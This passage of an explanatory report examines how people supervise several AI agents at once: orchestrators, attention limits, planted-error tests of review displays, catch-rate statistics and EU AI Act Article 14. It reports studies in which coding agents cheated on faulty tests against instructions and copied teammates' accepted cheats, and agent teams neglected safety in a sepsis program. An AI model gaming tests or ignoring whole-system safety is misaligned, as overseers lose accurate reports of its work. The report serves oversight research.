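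A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. It also reports that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, the related tendency to follow a faulty decision aid. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites newer studies in which oversight got worse when one operator had to monitor several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure or on cluttered displays.

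Paying less attention to a reliable system can be reasonable, since each check finds fewer errors. It becomes a mistake when attention falls faster than the error rate. Suppose 10% of an agent's results are wrong and the user catches 80% of those errors, so 2% of all results are uncaught errors. If a better agent is wrong only 3% of the time but the user catches 20% of its errors, uncaught errors rise to 2.4% of results.

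The 20-minute figure probably won't carry over to agents, because it comes from one simulation in which people watched instruments continuously. The danger of checking one agent's work while three others ask questions still applies. A user could set aside time only for checking, and decide in advance which results to check instead of relying on how trustworthy each agent seems. None of these studies tested either habit with AI agents.

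### Finding a limit by trial

Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring fan-out without the formula by adding robots until the person's results stop improving. For AI agents, the result to count is work that the user has checked and accepted, and that needed no later repairs. The number of finished sessions could rise just because the user was accepting work carelessly.

A person's limit can change quickly. In *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents*, Duthu (2026) describes going from a self-imposed maximum of two agents to as many as a dozen in eleven weeks and feeling less frazzled, though the bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing it. Long and colleagues report that participants in the ParallelPilot trial expected to be comfortable supervising 1.44 more agents with the dashboard, but the study didn't test whether they could.

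Hall limits the number of agents changing code to what the team can keep up with when reviewing and combining their work. The limit doesn't cover agents that only read and investigate, which can often run at the same time. Hall runs tasks in sequence if they change the same database, because giving each agent a separate copy of the files doesn't make them independent.

Hall also gives each run a clear end point. For example, it is better to ask an agent to add one specific check, show the test for it, and stop before changing the database's structure than to ask it to "improve the billing service," which has no clear end. A user can review the result of the specific request without reading the whole history, which shortens the interaction.

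Agents can also save the person's attention by spending their own time looking for answers. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats several agents' questions to one person as a scheduling problem in which an agent can look for the answer itself, even after asking. Answering the highest-priority question first is best if only the person can answer, every answer takes equally long, and the agents have no other work to do while they wait.

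### An orchestrator as the single point of contact

An orchestrator agent, which starts and directs the other agents and reports on them to the user, can also reduce the interaction time. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes this way of working in detail. Groth is the only person at Cindori, which makes Mac apps, and used to copy information between agents by hand, such as bug reports from a support session to a coding session, while trying to remember which agent was changing what.

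In late August 2026, Groth began to use one orchestrator per project. It did no building itself. It opened a visible session for each piece of work, collected questions and brought them to Groth in one place. Each session's title had a symbol for its purpose and a coloured mark for its status:

- green for a pull request that was ready for a decision;
- yellow for a session that needed input;
- red for a session that was stuck.

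Groth later dropped the coloured marks because the Claude app already showed each session's state, but kept the purpose symbols because the app's status didn't show what each session was for. Two status signals for one session can also conflict, and a mark in a title becomes outdated if the agent doesn't update it.

At first, the orchestrator saved less attention than Groth had hoped, because Groth still often had to open individual sessions. Groth reports that this improved after a move to Claude Code with a newer model, Opus 5.5. Each product or area of work now has its own orchestrator, and another above them follows up on stalled work and sends one digest each morning.

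In two weeks, Cindori's projects received 5,001 commits (saved sets of code changes). One app, Backdrop, received 2,028, more than in the previous five years. Commits are a poor measure of output, though, and Groth used to work for a day or more before making one. Merged pull requests are a better guide to supervision, and another app, Sensei, had 662 in five days. Even if Groth did nothing but review them for five eight-hour days, he would have less than four minutes for each, so other agents must do most of the checking. In his system, a fresh agent reviews each change before it joins the main code.

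If an orchestrator reduces the user's 8 minutes per run to one minute of reading a summary, the number of agents one person can run rises from 2.5 to 13 under the formula. But most of the gain comes from the user no longer checking the work, which is safe only if the agents check it well and the summary includes what they find.

An orchestrator doesn't necessarily finish the work sooner. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) compared coding agents that could hand parts of a task to helpers with agents that worked through it in sequence. Of the 366 cases that both solved, the agents with helpers were faster in only 102. They also used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens.

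paddo (2026), in *Bulldozers in the Forest*, proposes some rules for generated status reports that would also suit an orchestrator's digest. Ordinary code works out the status of each milestone from the plan, the task tracker and GitHub, and the model only writes the words. A closed ticket counts as a claim until a person confirms the milestone, and the report can say "insufficient evidence". No single colour stands for the whole project. The first run exposed places where the sources disagreed, but paddo had tried the system only once.

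### Problems that no agent reports

Even an accurate digest can't include a problem that no agent looked for. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager agent divided a software project among eight coding agents. The coding agents couldn't message one another, so the arrangement was much like an orchestrator and its workers.

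One project was a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

Teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, about 35 with two other models, and 5 or less with the remaining two. On a second project, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A user therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how well the model works alone.

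In the sepsis project, agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Each agent kept to its own part, and none took responsibility for the whole program. This explanation fitted the recommender less well.

In the sepsis project, the most reliable way to close the gap was for the manager to write down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and to make one coding agent responsible for the safety of the finished system, with authority to change any file. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close it. Telling the coding agents to report safety concerns to the manager didn't either, although many people would expect an orchestrator to work that way.

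The study used only Claude models, and its projects forced a choice between safety and cost, so the gaps don't show how often teams produce ordinary bugs. A user with an orchestrator can still easily copy the remedy by asking for one agent to test the combined result and for the digest to list the tests that agent ran.

### Errors that spread between agents

Agents that share a record of their work can also copy each other's bad behavior. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could pass the test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade.

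When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. When the team's record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record still cheated.

Some conditions limited the spread:

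- Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.
- Warnings from honest agents worked well if the record hadn't accepted the cheat. After one agent cheated, 61 of 80 others followed without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.
- Starting a new session helped. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation, but only 39% of the time when a fresh agent took over with written notes. The comparison rate was 32%.

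Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the figures don't show how common this is in ordinary work. But they show how one agent's error can spread to many others, which affects what a user can learn from spot checks.

If errors are independent, ten clean results are ten separate pieces of evidence about how reliable the agents are. If the sessions influence each other, the results carry less information. A standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent checks:

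$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here n is the number of checks and ρ is the correlation between errors in any two sessions, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if the sessions are always right or wrong together. Ten checks with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.8 independent checks. Ten clean results from one team are therefore weak evidence about another team, or about the same team after a bad example enters its record.

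The user can learn more from the same number of checks by spreading them across groups of agents that don't share a record. Once a check finds an error, the sessions to open next are those of agents that had access to the faulty work, because their errors are likely to be correlated. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

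## Testing whether a display helps people catch errors

A display can help people check finished work faster without helping them find more mistakes, as seemed to happen in the Microsoft study of web agents. Testing whether a display does both requires sessions that contain known errors.

### Planting the errors

A practical way to prepare such sessions is to take real runs that went well and introduce faults into some of them. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes software that records every response from an agent's tools during a sound run, then runs the agent again with one response changed. This gives two versions of the same task, one clean and one with a known fault.

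The tool is meant for testing agents, but its pairs of faulty and fault-free sessions would also suit a test of people. If half the participants get the fault-free version of each session and half get the faulty one, an unusually hard task can't make one display look worse. The tester first has to check that each faulty run still contains an error, because the agent may have noticed the changed response and worked around it.

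| Problem | How to plant it | When the clock starts | What counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | A tool returns an error that ends the run | When the run ends | The participant opens the session and finds the cause |
| Stall | A tool's reply never arrives | When the reply would normally have arrived | The participant stops or restarts the session |
| Unanswered question | The task lacks a fact that the agent needs | When the agent asks | The participant answers |
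| Silent error | The result is wrong but passes its checks | When the session shows "completed" | The participant rejects the work and names the error |

A test could then run as follows:

1. Prepare two sets of 20 sessions. In each set, 14 sessions are sound, three contain a silent error, and the other three are a visible failure, a stall and an unanswered question.
2. Run four sessions at a time, so that participants always have something else to look at.
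3. Give each participant one set with the display and the other without it. Half start with the display, and each set appears with it equally often.
4. Tell participants that some sessions contain problems, but not how many.
5. Allow the same access to traces, files and tests in both conditions. "Without the display" should mean the participant's usual windows and notifications, since almost anything would beat a blank screen.
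6. Decide in advance which result matters most. Here it is the catch rate for silent errors.

The time limit also affects the result. With unlimited time, people might check everything carefully whichever display they had. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. An hour for each set of 20 sessions would make participants choose where to look, as they have to in ordinary work.

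The size of the planted errors also affects how many people catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. A tester who plants only large errors will probably get a higher catch rate, whatever the display.

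A small pilot is worth running. Dissanayake and colleagues changed their interface and tasks after testing them on six people, and excluded those six people's results. They also lost two later participants to recording failures, so recruiting a few extra people makes sense.

### What to measure

**Time to notice** can be misleading because the average leaves out problems people missed. If a display helped people find easy problems quickly but made them miss hard ones, their average time would improve. A safer measure is the share of all planted problems that people notice within a set time, such as five minutes.

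A study should report the **catch rate** separately for each kind of problem. If participants catch every visible failure, stall and question but only one silent error in three, the combined rate is 67%, which hides the most important result, that they missed two thirds of the silent errors.

**False rejections** are sound sessions that a participant rejects. A test that counts only catches rewards suspicion, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out, and the remedy it proposes is to include correct statements that look surprising. For agents, this could be a sound session with an unusual but valid solution. The catch rate H and the false rejection rate F together give the participants' sensitivity:

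$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on a bell curve. It is infinite at 0% and 100%, so the usual correction adds half a case to each count and one case to each total.

Researchers should average confidence separately for right and wrong judgements, and stop the clock before the participant gives a rating. Asking participants how thoroughly they checked is also useful. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 when they had caught a silent error and 3.49 when they had missed it, whereas their confidence did not differ clearly.

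Finally, the tester should record whether people act on what they notice. The experts in *EduPanel* agreed much less with the planted errors than with the AI's correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings in 21% of cases when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right.

### A faster display that catches nothing extra

Suppose eight people take the test. With each version they judge 24 silent errors and 112 sound sessions between them, and get these invented results:

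| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors caught | 10 of 24 (42%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| Sound sessions rejected | 12 of 112 (11%) | 12 of 112 (11%) |
| All judgements correct | 81% | 81% |
| Average time per session | 180 sec | 135 sec |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Confidence when right | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Confidence when wrong | 3.9 | 5.6 |

People using the display still accept 14 of the 24 silent errors. They save a quarter of the time and feel surer of their judgements, so someone who read only the rows for overall accuracy, time and average confidence would probably buy the display. As in the Microsoft study, users' doubt is also a weaker sign of error. Their confidence is only 0.2 points lower when they are wrong than when they are right, compared with 1.3 points without the display.

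If people use the time saved to check more sessions, they get through about 27 an hour instead of 20, and the number of silent errors they accept rises from about 2.1 an hour to 2.7.

A second display might only make people more suspicious, so that they reject more sessions whether or not they contain errors. If they caught 15 of the 24 errors but also rejected 32 of the 112 sound sessions, the catch rate would rise to 63%, while sensitivity would fall from 1.0 to 0.9.

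### How many judgements the test needs

With 24 silent errors per condition, chance alone can produce a large difference or hide one. The usual formula for the number of independent judgements needed in each condition is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the catch rates without and with the display. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For a rise from 40% to 60%:

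$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.24 + 0.24)}{0.2^2} \approx 95$$

A rise from 40% to 50% would need about 385, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

The table shows what studies of different sizes could detect if each person judged three silent errors with the display and three without. It excludes sessions without errors and treats every judgement as independent.

| People | Silent errors judged per condition | Chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% | Rise from 40% that the study would detect 80% of the time |
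|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 | 29% | To 77% |
| 12 | 36 | 41% | To 71% |
| 16 | 48 | 52% | To 67% |
| 32 | 96 | 81% | To 60% |

The 2026 display experiments with 8 to 16 participants could detect only large improvements in the catch rate, so finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists. In the comparison by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants caught equally many wrong answers with each interface, but a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 28 percentage points worse to 28 points better. The researchers reported intervals because, as they acknowledged, the study had low statistical power.

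Small studies can also exaggerate a display's benefit. With 24 errors per condition, the difference in the share of errors caught has to reach about 28 percentage points to be statistically significant, so if the true improvement is 20 points, every significant result will overstate it.

**Repeated judgements by one person** aren't fully independent, because a careful person tends to catch more errors than a careless one. In Dissanayake and colleagues' data, 35 participants had two recorded results for silent errors. Of these, 16 caught exactly one error, and the totals imply that six caught both and 13 caught neither. After allowing for the improvement between rounds, the correlation between a person's two results is about 0.1, although with so few people it could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to 0.4.

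The effect on sample size depends on the design. If each person uses only one version and judges three silent errors, a correlation of 0.1 raises the requirement from 95 judgements per condition to 114, or 38 people in each group and 76 in total. If each person uses both versions, their general carefulness affects both results and mostly cancels out, so the requirement falls to about 86 judgements per condition, or 29 people in total.

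But that calculation assumes the display helps everyone equally. If it helps some people and distracts others, adding people strengthens the sample more than adding judgements per person. For example, 32 people who each judge three errors per condition are a much stronger sample than eight people who each judge 12, although both give 96 judgements per condition.

The analysis also has to keep each person's judgements together. When Dissanayake and colleagues compared catch rates after a visible failure, their main test shuffled participants between groups, keeping all of each participant's judgements together. They used a second test, which treated every task as separate, only as a cross-check. If everyone sees the same six errors, the result may hold only for those six, so it is better to draw each person's errors from a pool of at least two dozen.

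### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Even a large test can overestimate the catch rate, because errors are usually more common in experiments than in ordinary work. Half of the answers in the Microsoft comparison were wrong, and in the "Looks Fine to Me" experiment the agent's first version was wrong in four of six tasks.

Psychologists have studied this problem in visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate in one simulated baggage search. Targets can be even rarer in real searches, such as breast screening in North America, which finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired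 basic research in medical image perception*.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They cite miss rates that rise from 10% to between 30% and 40% or more when targets become rarer and nothing else changes. People's ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed, but they wanted much more evidence before reporting a target, a very large shift that averaged 1.8 standard deviations. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so that average may be too high.

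Suppose that, in a model with two bell curves, a person with a sensitivity of 2.56 misses 10% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of sound work. If the person's threshold for rejecting work rises by 0.8 standard deviations, misses increase to 32% and false rejections fall to 2%, even though the person is just as good at telling errors from sound work. Raising the threshold somewhat is sensible when errors are rare, but becomes harmful when a miss does much more damage than a false rejection.

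People may also stop looking sooner or stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

Experience doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and describes it as difficult to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies in earlier experiments, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, and these bursts also increased false alarms.

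These experiments used images. Checking an agent's code or research takes longer and involves more reasoning, so the size of the effect may well differ. Even so, a test with frequent errors is more likely to overestimate than underestimate the share of errors people catch in everyday use.

Testing with realistically rare errors takes many sessions. If one session in 20 contained a silent error, collecting 95 judgements of sessions with errors would require 1,900 sessions per condition, or 95 hours of checking at three minutes each. A reasonable compromise is to compare displays at a higher error rate, such as the 15% in the test above, and treat the catch rates as overestimates. Participants also shouldn't learn the right answer after every session, because Caruso and colleagues found that such feedback made the shift in threshold larger.

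### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, which includes noticing and correcting errors. The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the current text. The table lists the article's main requirements, with measurements that could provide evidence that a system meets each one.

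| The overseer must be able to | Possible measurement |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits, monitor it, and detect and address anomalies | Catch rate and time to notice for each kind of problem |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Errors accepted, and confidence when wrong |
| Interpret its output correctly | Errors correctly explained, and sound work rejected |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Share of noticed errors that the person corrects |
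| Intervene, or stop it safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure | Time until the agent really stops, and the state it leaves behind |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify these measurements or set a minimum catch rate, and it requires the oversight abilities it lists only "as appropriate and proportionate". For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration, border and asylum uses.

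Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. An agent that fixes a shop's website would normally fall outside both groups, but one that screens job applicants could fall under Annex III.

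Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, left its wording alone but postponed it:

- Systems under Annex III have to comply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026.
- Systems under Annex I have to comply from 2 August 2028.
- Systems already on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 in any case.

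The amendment also narrows which products Article 14 covers. The article will no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery rules. For other products under Annex I, the Commission can limit Article 14 where existing safety law gives at least equal protection.

Spain's AI supervisory agency suggests a similar test in a non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025). A "forced error" mode deliberately produces some wrong outputs to see whether the people in charge notice. In its example, a system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to reject it and enter the right one. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real error.

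Such a test would be better evidence of effective oversight than a record that staff had taken a course on automation bias, since training alone doesn't prevent the bias.
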